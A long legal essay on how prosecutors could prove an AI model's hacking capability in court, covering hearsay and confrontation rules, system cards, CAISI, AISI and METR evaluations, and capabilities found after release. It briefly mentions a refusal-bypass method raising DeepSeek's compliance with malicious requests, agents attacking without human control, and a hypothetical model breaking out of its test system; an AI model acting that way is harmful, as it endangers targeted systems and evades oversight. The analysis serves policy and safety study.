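A developer's own findings can hurt it as well as help it. In September Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. Mowshowitz cites a later estimate by METR that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as three times as fast. A company whose own threshold is a doubling might regard 1.9 as a pass, but a jury applying the Sanders bill could easily decide that research moving 1.9 times as fast is "greatly" accelerated.

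If a system card includes an outside tester's findings, the prosecutor may argue that the company adopted them by publishing them. METR (2026) summarised its tests of Opus 5.5 for Anthropic's card, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. But METR had access for only 10 business days, half the time the EU's Code of Practice usually expects, and didn't set out to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. The defence could fairly object if the prosecutor presented the summary as confirmation that the model had crossed one.

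### Tests by a rival company

The hearsay exception for a party's own statements doesn't cover a rival's findings, because the accused company didn't make them. The rival would normally have to send a witness. The defence would ask that witness how much business the rival expects to gain from a conviction, whether the testers used the product that customers get, and whether they tested their own model equally hard.

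Anthropic says its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers or from public leaderboards, but it ran some of the tests itself. If Anthropic only copied OpenAI's score, the prosecutor should get the original from OpenAI, but if Anthropic ran the test, the prosecutor needs the transcripts. A chart that ranks a competitor's own model first is mostly advertising, but a recorded break-in is useful even if a competitor produced it, as long as another expert can verify it.

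Results are better evidence when several companies use the same outside test. Epoch AI reports results on one such test from the security company Irregular, which confirmed that the laboratories' figures were comparable. Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of the test's long hacking tasks, while Meta's Muse Spark completed none.

### The suit that quotes the developers

Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced a civil suit on 12 November by four non-profit groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups, whose lawyers include some from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, are asking a California court for an injunction under the state's unfair competition law.

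Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on the companies' own statements for much of its introduction. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also quotes Anthropic's warning, in the filing for its share offering, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," and describe attacks that AI agents carried out without human control, including the Hugging Face break-in.

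A prosecutor would have to check who made each statement and when. The complaint quotes a blog post that Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he and others founded OpenAI, so the post isn't OpenAI's statement unless the company later adopted it. Elon Musk was running SpaceX when he compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, but AI was hardly within the scope of his job at a rocket company. Either remark would be admissible against the man who made it.

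Most of these quotations are forecasts about AI in general. They may help persuade a civil judge that the companies recognised the dangers of what they were building. They would prove almost nothing under the example offence, because a jury couldn't infer from Amodei's 25% whether any particular model can break into a well-defended system.

### Would developers stop testing?

If a test can help convict the company that runs it, the company has a reason to run fewer tests or to have its lawyers supervise them. Supervision by lawyers gives only limited protection, because under *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the attorney-client privilege covers what employees tell the company's lawyers so that the lawyers can give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A prosecutor could still ask an engineer whether the model broke in during a test.

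Judges are also reluctant to shield ordinary business reports just because lawyers commissioned them. After the bank Capital One was hacked in 2019, its lawyers had the security company Mandiant investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report in 2020, finding that it would have commissioned much the same work without any prospect of a lawsuit. Developers need capability assessments to decide whether to release a model, so a prosecutor could argue that they too would have commissioned the work anyway. The privilege doesn't cover communications meant to further a crime, such as asking a lawyer how to disguise an illegal release.

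A developer that avoids testing may still be treated as knowing that its model is dangerous. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated this as wilful blindness, which counts as knowledge. To be wilfully blind, the accused must have believed that a fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer that cancelled its hacking tests after an early version of the model broke out of its test system might meet that standard, but one that never thought to run them probably wouldn't, since carelessness isn't enough.

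Wilful blindness replaces proof of what the developer knew, but not proof of what the model can do. The prosecutor would still need someone else's tests, and the developer might have been the only company with the access and staff to run good ones.

Lawmakers can require testing, and a corporation couldn't refuse by claiming that the results would incriminate it. But if the law lets developers choose the tests, they can choose easy ones. Lawmakers could also reward testing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February, would protect developers from liability for certain disasters if they didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and have published a safety plan and a summary of their test results. The bill wouldn't stop a prosecutor from using those results, and it only covers liability for harm,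 so it offers no protection from the example offence.

An audit privilege would go further by keeping the findings out of court. Oregon created one for companies' environmental audits in 1993, and many other states followed. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed these privileges and instead offered lower penalties to companies that promptly report and correct violations. Federal law does protect some reports that hospitals make to improve patient safety, but a judge can release them for a criminal case if they contain important evidence of a crime and that evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere. With a capability offence, a similar exception could leave the privilege with little effect, because the finding that the model is dangerous is itself evidence of the crime.

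How the legislature defines the crime may matter more than any privilege. Under the example offence, a developer that finds the capability before release can avoid committing a crime by not releasing the model, so it has good reason to test early. A ban on developing or possessing such a model, like the one in the Sanders bill, removes that reason, because finding the capability would show that the developer might already be breaking the law.

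## Can a government institute's findings be used against the accused?

A prosecutor has no system card to quote if the developer avoided testing, and even if it did test, an executive on trial may be able to keep her company's findings from the jury. A government institute's findings might fill the gap. Suppose CAISI, the US institute, ran the example test before the model's release, recorded 3 break-ins in 200 runs with added tools, and concluded in a report that the model could break into well-defended systems. The prosecutor couldn't simply hand that report to the jury, however authoritative it looked.

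### An exception that favours the accused

CAISI's report is hearsay if the prosecutor offers it to prove what the model can do. Rule 803(8) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception for public records, including "factual findings from a legally authorized investigation". But the exception covers such findings only in a civil case or against the government in a criminal one. The same report could therefore help win a federal civil suit against a developer but be useless, on its own, for convicting that developer.

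The rule doesn't bar the defence from using an institute's findings. If CAISI had concluded that the model couldn't do the task, the developer could offer that conclusion, and the government would have to show that it was untrustworthy to keep it out. The TBA Law Blog, published by the Tennessee Bar Association, notes that the federal rule gives defendants access to a wide range of agency findings. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), a civil case about a Navy report on a plane crash, the Supreme Court held that the exception covers an investigator's conclusions as well as the facts. The developer might still have to persuade the judge that testing it had agreed to voluntarily was a "legally authorized investigation".

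Rule 803(8) also covers matters that officials observe while under a legal duty to report them, but in criminal cases it excludes anything law-enforcement personnel observed. That exclusion could apply to CAISI's scientists even though they aren't police officers. In *United States v. Oates* (1977), a federal appeals court treated a Customs Service chemist as law-enforcement personnel and refused to admit his report, even as an ordinary business record. Other courts have read these limits more narrowly, so a prosecutor might get CAISI's routine logs admitted, but would still need a witness for the conclusion that the model is "able" to break in.

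### The right to confront the laboratory

Evidence that the hearsay rule allows can still be excluded under the Sixth Amendment, which gives the accused the right to confront "the witnesses against him". Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), a prosecutor can't use an absent person's "testimonial" statement (one made mainly to create evidence for a prosecution), however reliable it seems, unless that person is unavailable and the defence has already had a chance to cross-examine them.

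In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), Justice Kagan traced how this applies to laboratories. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors had proved that a substance was cocaine with certificates from analysts who didn't testify. The Court held that this violated the defendant's right to confront the witnesses against him. It refused to make an exception for neutral scientific testing, because cross-examination might show that an analyst had chosen a poor test or misread the result. It also rejected the argument that the defence could have summoned the analysts itself, because the prosecutor is responsible for producing the witnesses.

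In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the analyst who measured a driver's blood alcohol was on unpaid leave by the time of the trial. The state called a colleague who knew the method but had taken no part in the test. The Court held that the colleague's testimony could not replace the analyst's, because the colleague couldn't say what the analyst had done or expose any mistakes or lies.

In *Williams v. Illinois* (2012), a private laboratory had produced a DNA profile from a rape victim's swabs, and a state analyst testified that it matched Sandy Williams. Four justices thought the analyst could mention the laboratory's result to explain her own opinion. The other five disagreed, but one of them, Clarence Thomas, voted to uphold the conviction because he thought the laboratory's report was too informal to be testimonial. Lower courts had to guess which reasoning to follow.

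The Court returned to the question in *Smith*. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at the Arizona state laboratory, tested drugs that police had found in a shed with Jason Smith. She left the laboratory before his trial, so Greggory Longoni, who had no connection to the case, read her records and gave the jury his "independent opinion", which matched hers. The Court held that when an expert repeats an absent analyst's statement to support his own opinion, and the statement supports that opinion only if it is true, the prosecutor is using the statement for its truth. The accused then has the right to cross-examine the analyst if her statement was testimonial. Justice Alito agreed only with the result and called the ruling a "crippling wound on modern evidence law".

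A CAISI scientist who had read the report on the example test but taken no part in the work would be in Longoni's position. She could explain how the institute usually tests models, or what three break-ins in 200 runs would mean if they happened, but someone else would have to prove that they did.

The answer could depend on why the institute ran the test, because the Court left open which laboratory records are testimonial. It suggested that an analyst's quality-control records and notes to herself may not be, and that ordinary scientific studies seldom cause a problem. A test that CAISI ran to help a developer choose its safeguards looks more like such records and studies, whereas one that prosecutors requested after opening an investigation is almost certainly testimonial. If a capability offence existed, the distinction would be less clear, because the institute's staff would know that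 any positive result might end up in court. Showing that a report isn't testimonial would help the prosecutor little, though, because the report would still be hearsay.

### Who has to testify for a team

Rast worked alone, but a capability assessment usually takes several people. In the example test, one person might build the target systems, another write the prompts and run the model, and others read the transcripts and draft the report. Forensic laboratories already have this problem. According to *Smith v. Arizona and the Problem of Teams* (Sharp, 2026), between 14 and 30 people may contribute to the forensic work for one case.

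Lower courts disagree about how many of the people involved in a test must appear. In *State v. Hale* (2024), an Ohio appeals court found a violation where two DNA analysts who had written the final reports described laboratory work they had neither done nor watched. In *State v. Shea* (2024), a Minnesota court accepted a technical reviewer because she had independently checked the machine-generated DNA profiles. This may not be consistent with *Smith*, according to Sharp, since a reviewer who wasn't there has to take the tester's word for what happened. A Louisiana court also let a supervisor testify, based on his later review, that the laboratory had followed its procedures. The defendant asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the state's *Brief in Opposition* (Murrill and Aguiñaga, 2026) argued against it in April.

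NC Criminal Law's *Considering Recent Confrontation Clause Cases from the Court of Appeals* (2026) describes two conflicting rulings by North Carolina's appeals court. On 20 May, in *State v. Holt*, the court held that an analyst should not have presented a blood-alcohol result from a test that a colleague had run. The analyst had reviewed the data and done his own calculations, but he hadn't been able to check the sample for clots or the container for leaks. The state's supreme court has temporarily stayed that ruling. Two weeks later, in *State v. Wise*, the appeals court let a supervisor testify about toxicology tests that someone else had run, because the values came from the laboratory's instruments.

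A badly prepared target can undermine the example test, just as a clotted sample can undermine a blood test. A reviewer could read every command the model typed and still not know that a colleague had forgotten a security update or left a password in a file. The prosecutor should therefore call the person who built the targets. Whoever ran the model should also testify, especially if they restarted or discarded any runs by hand.

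This takes planning. In the New Mexico Court of Appeals' *State of New Mexico v. Christopher Eric Gabaldon* (2026), the state had cut its list of witnesses from a private DNA laboratory to four analysts and reviewers, none of them technicians. The Supreme Court decided *Smith* ten days before the trial was due to start.

If the model's weights and the targets survive, the prosecutor in an AI case can have a new witness rerun a hacking test and testify about the result, instead of calling the original tester. Other kinds of evidence often don't allow this; nobody can repeat an autopsy years later, for example. In *United States v. Moore* (2024), a federal court in Ohio allowed an analyst to testify in place of a colleague because she had retested the same sample herself. The new result may, however, be worse for the prosecutor, because a model that broke in only three times might not break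 in at all in another 200 runs.

### Can a machine be a witness?

Under the federal rules, only a person can make a statement, so the tested model's commands and an automatic log of the run aren't hearsay. North Carolina's supreme court took the same view of machine-generated data in *State v. Lester* (2025), a case about phone records, and added that such data isn't testimonial.

Under this reasoning, a person who read a transcript and wrote "this run succeeded" for use in a prosecution would have to face cross-examination, but an AI grader that wrote the same words would not, because it would not be a witness. The defence would instead have to challenge the grader's reliability under Rule 702.

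But people shape what the machine produces. Sharp points out that an accused could reasonably ask what an absent analyst had entered into it. For the example test, that includes the prompts, the tools and the time limit. A spreadsheet of results is also only partly machine output if a tester changed a failure to a success after reading the transcript. Calling everything "raw data" hides the human input. In *People v. Peterson* (2024), a Michigan court sent a case back because it couldn't tell what the parties meant by the term. In *Gourley v. State* (2025), a Texas court was satisfied that an expert had drawn his own conclusions from data an absent analyst had produced.

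In *State v. Phillips*, another North Carolina decision from May 2026, the appeals court let a nurse give her opinion that photographs in another nurse's report showed strangulation, because she could examine the photographs herself. The court contrasted the photographs with drug and DNA tests, whose accuracy depends on whether the absent analyst did the work properly. The transcript of a break-in is quite like a photograph, since any competent security expert can follow what the model did. The claim that the target was well defended is more like a drug test, since it depends on whether absent staff did their work properly.

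An institute may also use a contractor's results. Denning's *State v. Tate* discusses a 2025 decision in which the North Carolina appeals court found no violation when a state expert relied partly on a private laboratory's DNA results. After *Holt*, a prosecutor would be unwise to rely on that decision.

### The more flexible English rules

English judges have much more freedom to admit an absent tester's work. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, hearsay is admissible if it falls within an exception, if the parties agree, or if the judge thinks the interests of justice require it. Section 117 covers documents created in the course of a business, profession or office, which could include a log from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). If someone prepared the document for a criminal case, the prosecution must also show that the person who supplied the information is unavailable for a recognised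 reason, such as illness, or can't be expected to remember the details.

Section 127 lets an expert base an opinion on preparatory work that someone else did for the case, as long as the prosecution gives notice and identifies that person. If the defence asks, the judge can still insist on hearing from that person. An English court would have been more likely than the US Supreme Court to accept Longoni's testimony.

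Section 129 of the Act is stricter about machine output that depends on information a person supplied. The prosecution has to prove that the information was accurate. Suppose a scorer checks whether the model has found a secret code by using a list of correct codes that a tester typed in. The prosecution would have to prove that the list was right.

Judges can also exclude hearsay that would make the trial unfair, or stop a case that depends on unconvincing hearsay. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. United Kingdom* (2011) that a conviction can be fair even if it rests mainly on an absent witness's statement, but only with strong safeguards. If AISI's test were the main proof of the capability, a careful prosecutor would call the testers as witnesses anyway.

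### What the institutes can offer a court

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Department of Commerce. It sees unreleased models because developers agree to show them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, records that by June 2026 CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April, the White House briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release, but its June order only set up a voluntary framework.

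AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and relies on the same kind of cooperation. Both institutes publish some of their results, but they have good reason to leave out anything that would help an attacker or expose a company's secrets.

CAISI's staff can testify, but less freely for the defense than for the prosecution. When the United States is a party to a case, Commerce Department regulations generally bar employees from appearing as expert witnesses for anyone else. A federal prosecutor could therefore call a CAISI scientist to explain the three break-ins, but the developer couldn't call another to explain the 200 failures with plain prompts unless the department or a judge made an exception. The developer could still cross-examine the government's witness and offer CAISI's written findings under Rule 803(8).

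An institute might not want to testify, because if its evidence sent one developer's executives to prison, other developers would have good reason to stop sharing unreleased models with it. Voluntary access works best when a bad result can, at worst, delay a release.

### Two published assessments

In September 2025, CAISI released an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ran the models on its own servers, using their published weights, and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. On software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When the testers used a common method of bypassing refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

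Neither figure would prove the example offence. A comparison doesn't show whether either model can break into a well-defended system, and a model that agrees to help with an attack may give useless help. Because CAISI tested the weights directly, the results also don't cover any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service.

The government's presentation of the results would also help the defence. President Trump had instructed CAISI in his AI Action Plan to examine Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced the findings as evidence of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI. Eric Hartford, who develops open-weight models, accused the institute of presenting ordinary weaknesses of such models as a security scare. The measurements may well be right, but a lawyer defending DeepSeek would first use the press release to question the institute's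 impartiality.

AISI's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, comes much closer to the example offence. The institute built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to carry it out. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 7% to 65%, but even the lower end is well above the 1.5% in the example test.

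AISI also warned that its network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. It couldn't say for sure that the model could attack well-defended systems. The prosecutor has to prove that it could, so the defence would ask the tester to read out the warning. The prosecutor could at least reply that an institute seeking a conviction would be unlikely to have volunteered it.

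### Whose side is the tester on?

The defence could argue that an institute which needs developers' goodwill can't be independent of them. This argument is weak for a developer that cooperated with the institute, because dependence should have made the testers too lenient. It is stronger for a company that didn't cooperate, whose competitors talk regularly to the testers and may have helped them get the best performance from the competitors' own models. The prosecutor would respond by producing the full records and letting the defence repeat the test.

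Work done directly for prosecutors is more worrying, because the institute would know which result its client wanted. In 2009 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended removing public forensic laboratories from the control of police and prosecutors. An institute could reduce the risk of bias by having its staff test several models without knowing which one the charge concerned.

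The government may be in a separate dispute with the accused. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

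Suppose CAISI reported that an Anthropic model could do what the example offence forbids. CAISI belongs to a different department, and the dispute is no evidence that its scientists would distort a test. But both departments answer to the same president, so the defence could fairly ask who ordered the test, who outside the institute saw the draft and whether they changed it. It could also bring up the export-control directive of 12 June. CSIS reports that the federal government used the directive to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who aren't US citizens. Jurors might reasonably want to hear from someone outside the government.

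METR is the obvious candidate. It is a private non-profit, so no minister or cabinet secretary directs its work, and the Commerce Department's restrictions on testimony don't apply to its staff. But its reports are hearsay too, and because METR isn't a public office, the defence couldn't rely on Rule 803(8) to get them admitted.

METR also depends on developers for access. It has worked closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither could easily call it hostile, but a smaller rival on trial might call it too friendly with the large developers. A prosecutor would have the strongest evidence if CAISI and METR had reached the same result separately, using different targets and scorers. Their agreement would be very weak evidence if both had used the same faulty scorer.

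### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would create a licensed profession of outside evaluators. Under the July text, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would each have to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. They would have to give it unredacted records and access to systems and staff. The verifier would report at least every six months and describe its methods and anything that limited its work.

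To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose where its money came from. It would still work for the developer that chose it, which is a familiar weakness of company audits. As a check, the bill would let the department order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding.

The bill would give prosecutors a lot of material, because the Attorney General could demand the unredacted reports and the records behind them, which developers and verifiers would have to keep for at least five years. But it doesn't make the reports admissible at a criminal trial. The defence would argue that verifiers' reports are testimonial because verifiers could refer violations to the Attorney General. The people who did the tests would probably still have to appear in court.

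A verifier would also judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is a different question from what the model can do. A model with excellent safeguards could pass even if it were much better at hacking than a model that failed because its safeguards were careless. A prosecutor trying to prove what a model is "able" to do would therefore need the test results behind the verdict.

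The bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements for outside evaluation. CSIS reports that Illinois recently approved such a requirement in S.B. 315, while California and New York dropped theirs before their bills became law.

The U.S. House of Representatives text would make it a crime to wilfully violate an order from the Secretary of Commerce, but not to build or release a capable model. The Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The prosecutor would have to prove that the accused knew about the order and disobeyed it, which is much easier than proving what the model can do.

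## What if the capability comes to light only after release?

Suppose the developer, a government institute and an outside evaluator all tested a model before its release, and none of them got it to break into anything. A year later, a researcher shows that it can. Whether the developer committed the example offence on the day of release depends first on where the ability came from.

### Where a late ability comes from

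The model may have had the capability at release, but nobody looked for it properly. In that case the developer deployed a model able to do what the statute forbids, so, leaving aside whether it knew, it committed the offence on the day of release. The best evidence would be a break-in by the model, running on the released weights and using prompts and tools that already existed on that day.

Something close to this happened in 2025. OpenAI released its o3 model in April, and in May the security researcher Sean Heelan reported that o3 had found an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. He had used only the ordinary model and a large piece of the kernel's code. He had first tested o3 on a flaw he already knew about. It found that flaw in 8 of 100 runs with a small piece of code and in 1 of 100 with the larger piece. A tester who stopped after 20 runs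 on the larger piece would probably have reported that o3 couldn't find the flaw. Heelan's discovery wouldn't prove the example offence, because he chose which code to search and the model found the new flaw without exploiting it.

The hardest situation to classify is one where better prompts or tools also bring out an ability later. If "able" means able with the tools available at release, the developer committed no offence by releasing the model. If it means the weights already held enough skill for some future tool to draw on, the developer did commit an offence, though nobody could have shown it then.

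Software built after a model's release can greatly improve its results. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and it scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles. Within weeks the start-up Poetiq had raised that to 54% with software that made the model check and revise its answers, although the cost of each puzzle rose from about 80 cents to about $31. In hacking, Singer, Lucas and colleagues reported in 2025 that popular models could not carry out attacks across a whole network with the prompting methods then in use. They built a tool that turned a model's broad commands, such as to scan a network or infect a machine, into detailed steps. With the tool, models achieved at least some of their goals in nine of ten simulated networks, and even small models achieved all their goals in five. A prosecutor would cite the success in nine networks, but the defence could argue that the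 small models' results show that most of the capability came from the tool.

If somebody else trained the ability into the model, the original developer didn't commit the example offence by releasing it, because the offence's wording doesn't cover what a model could become. The person who did the training may have committed it by deploying the altered model. To show whether the training created the ability or revealed it, an expert would compare the original weights with the altered ones and read the training examples.

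Such training can be quick. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 worked examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The original model had solved 8 of the 30 problems in a mathematics contest, and the trained model solved 17 when it was made to think for longer.

The developer may also add the capability later, in an update. In that case the first release was lawful, and the relevant date is the day the updated version went live. METR found in 2024 that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had raised its score on a set of agent tasks by 26 percentage points, about the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A prosecutor needs stored copies and deployment logs for the versions before and after the update, including the tools each version could use, because an update can add a capability without changing the weights.

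### Testing last year's model today

A retrospective test starts with a stored copy of the weights as released, because testing any other version would not establish what the developer released. The expert also has to decide whether to use the methods available at release or those available at trial.

Suppose the dates in the example test were different, and the model failed all 200 runs at release with the best tools then available. A year later, the same weights succeed in 3 of 200 runs with new tools. If the court accepts only the methods available at release, the prosecutor has no break-in to show the jury, and the judge should probably stop the case. If the court accepts current methods, the prosecutor has three break-ins and can argue that the weights haven't changed since the developer released them.

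Three successes with the new tools and none with the old don't show that the new tools made any difference, so the expert should run the model many more times with the old tools. If its success rate was always about 1.5%, another 2,000 runs should give about 30 break-ins, and the choice of date would hardly matter. If all 2,000 failed, the 95% upper limit on the old rate would be about 0.15%, a tenth of the new rate. The defence would then have good evidence that the new tools had raised the success rate, and it could ask the expert to give the same tools to other models of the same age.

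To judge whether a target system was well defended, the expert should also rebuild it with the defences that such systems had on the day the model was released. Late testing does let the prosecutor prove more easily that the model didn't simply reproduce a flaw from its training data, because a flaw that researchers discovered after the release can't have been in that data. The expert has to keep the model off the internet, where it could look the flaw up, and check that the new tools don't already contain the answer.

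A prosecutor could compare later testing of the model to DNA testing, since courts convict people with techniques that didn't exist at the time of the crime. The comparison works only if the new method measures the model better without adding any capability, because a DNA test doesn't create the evidence it detects. If the expert can rule out that the method added the capability, using current methods to establish what the weights could do seems fair to me. But it would be unfair to use the same results to show what the developer ought to have known.

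Considering only the testing methods available at release also creates difficulties. The court would have to decide whether a method becomes available when somebody publishes it or only when testers commonly use it. A developer might also have had a better method of its own and not used it, and it shouldn't benefit because nobody else had thought of that method.

### Guilt without knowledge

Under *Staples*, a federal court would probably require proof that the accused knew about the capability. An executive whose tests had not found it would then have a strong defence. But American law has an exception for people who run businesses that can endanger the public.

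In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, whose company bought drugs from manufacturers, repackaged them and shipped some that were mislabelled or too weak. The prosecutor didn't have to prove that he knew about these defects. The Court reasoned that Congress had preferred to put the risk on people who could at least find out about the danger, instead of on customers who couldn't protect themselves.

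In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court explained who counts as responsible. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. He knew about the problem and said he had relied on subordinates to deal with it. The Court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and he hadn't done so. It also recognised a defence, because the law demands great vigilance but not what is "objectively impossible". If an executive offers evidence that she was powerless to prevent the violation, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she wasn't.

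Clean tests alone do not show that an executive was powerless. The prosecutor would say that the executive could have ordered better ones. In *United States v. Y. Hata & Co.* (1976), birds got into a food company's warehouse, and the company eventually kept them out with a large wire cage. An appeals court rejected the company's defence of impossibility because the cage was nothing new and the company could have built it sooner. The same reasoning would apply to an executive whose staff skipped a well-known test method.

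The executive would have a much better argument if the ability appeared only with a tool that nobody had invented when she released the model. The prosecutor would reply that she could still have refused to release it. If a court accepted that, the defence would never succeed, because a developer can always decide not to release. Her case also differs from Park's, because his company could get rid of the rats and keep selling food, while she could avoid the risk only by not selling the model at all.

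Courts may also refuse to extend these cases to a serious crime. Park was fined $250. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg company executives whose eggs had spread salmonella. They hadn't known that the eggs were contaminated, but the court stressed that they had been careless. Those were misdemeanours, and nothing in the cases suggests that a court would imprison someone for 20 years on the same basis. In English law, a job title usually isn't enough to convict someone. Under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a director is guilty of the company's offence only if she consented to it, connived at it or contributed to it by neglect.

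Some scholars want more offences that don't require proof of fault. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that AI agents create a "responsibility gap" when they do harm that neither the user nor the developer could predict. He proposes strict liability for developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk. That would fill the gap, but Krook is writing about agents that commit crimes. When a model has an ability that nobody has used, there is not yet any harm to answer for, and the case for punishing an executive who had no way of knowing about it is much weaker.

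### What the developer could have foreseen

A legislature could take a middle course and punish a developer that knew of a serious risk or should have foreseen it. The prosecutor would then need evidence that the risk was known or foreseeable on the day of release.

Trend data would prove less than it seems to, because the charge concerns a model already released, whose weights don't change as newer models improve. METR's time horizons show that new models keep managing longer tasks, so a developer should expect its next model to be better at hacking, but they don't show that the released model would become more capable.

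Records of gains in existing models are more useful. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues raised a model's score on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%, mainly by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Davidson and colleagues surveyed such improvements in 2023 and found that most helped as much as training with more than five times the computing power. No large developer could now claim not to know that such gains are possible. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy called for new assessments once six months' worth of better elicitation methods had accumulated.

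Still, a developer can know that models often get better with new tools without knowing that this one would learn to break into well-defended systems. The developer's own test results might be evidence that it had this more specific knowledge. If the model's hacking score was still rising at the token limit, as in McFadyen and colleagues' tests, the developer released it despite a specific warning that the test hadn't measured its full ability. It would be a similar warning if the model had completed 11 of an attack's 12 steps.

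An internal forecast could be the most damaging document. Suppose the developer's staff wrote before release that there was a 30% chance of somebody getting the model to break into such systems within a year. If the chief executive read that forecast, it would be good evidence of recklessness. It would not prove what the model can do, or that the forecasters expected a break-in, since they thought one probably wouldn't happen.

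Jurors will also know what happened after release. In an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), 24% of participants who assessed a flood risk in advance thought a city should pay for a precaution, while 57% of those who learned that the flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to pay. The defence in a capability trial should therefore show the jury the evidence available at release in the order the developer received it.

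### Two bills on modified models

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, published two model bills that rely heavily on foreseeability. Both cover civil liability for harm, not criminal punishment.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat the developer as the manufacturer of a defective model unless somebody else had substantially altered it. The developer would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the alteration changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release or at the last update, and that it caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning and clever prompting would not count as substantial alteration, nor would any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable".

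A developer would remain responsible in most cases where an ability is discovered after release, but not if a third party had trained in something truly unexpected. An update would also move the date for judging foreseeability, so a developer that kept improving an old model couldn't rely on what people knew when it was first released. Courts would consider whether the developer tested the model again after a material change. The developer would have to keep its records for six years.

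Under the bill, courts would judge a model by the state of the art at the time of the conduct, but a developer that met that standard could still lose. The developer also couldn't argue that the model "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design".

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* goes further and would not require proof of fault for disasters, such as those that kill 100 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by that model, or by any model derived from it, within five years of release. Five years is a long time in AI, and on the day of release the developer could only guess at much of what strangers might do with the weights in the fifth year. Liability on that basis may be acceptable when the question is whether the developer or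 the victims should bear the loss, but it would be a poor reason to imprison somebody.

### Continued supply and silence

A legislature can avoid much of this problem by punishing what the developer does after it learns of the capability. If an engineer has shown the chief executive three verified break-ins, for example, the court doesn't need to ask what the executive could have foreseen a year earlier.

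One version of the offence is continuing to supply the model after the capability comes to light. If customers use the model on the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off, so each further day of supply is a choice. The word "deploying" may not cover those days, though. In *Toussie v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court said that a crime should count as continuing only if Congress clearly meant it to or the nature of the crime requires it. Whether the offence is continuing also affects the deadline for charges, which is generally five years in federal law. A statute could settle the question by making it an offence to "continue to provide" the model. A developer that has published the weights can take down its own copy, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

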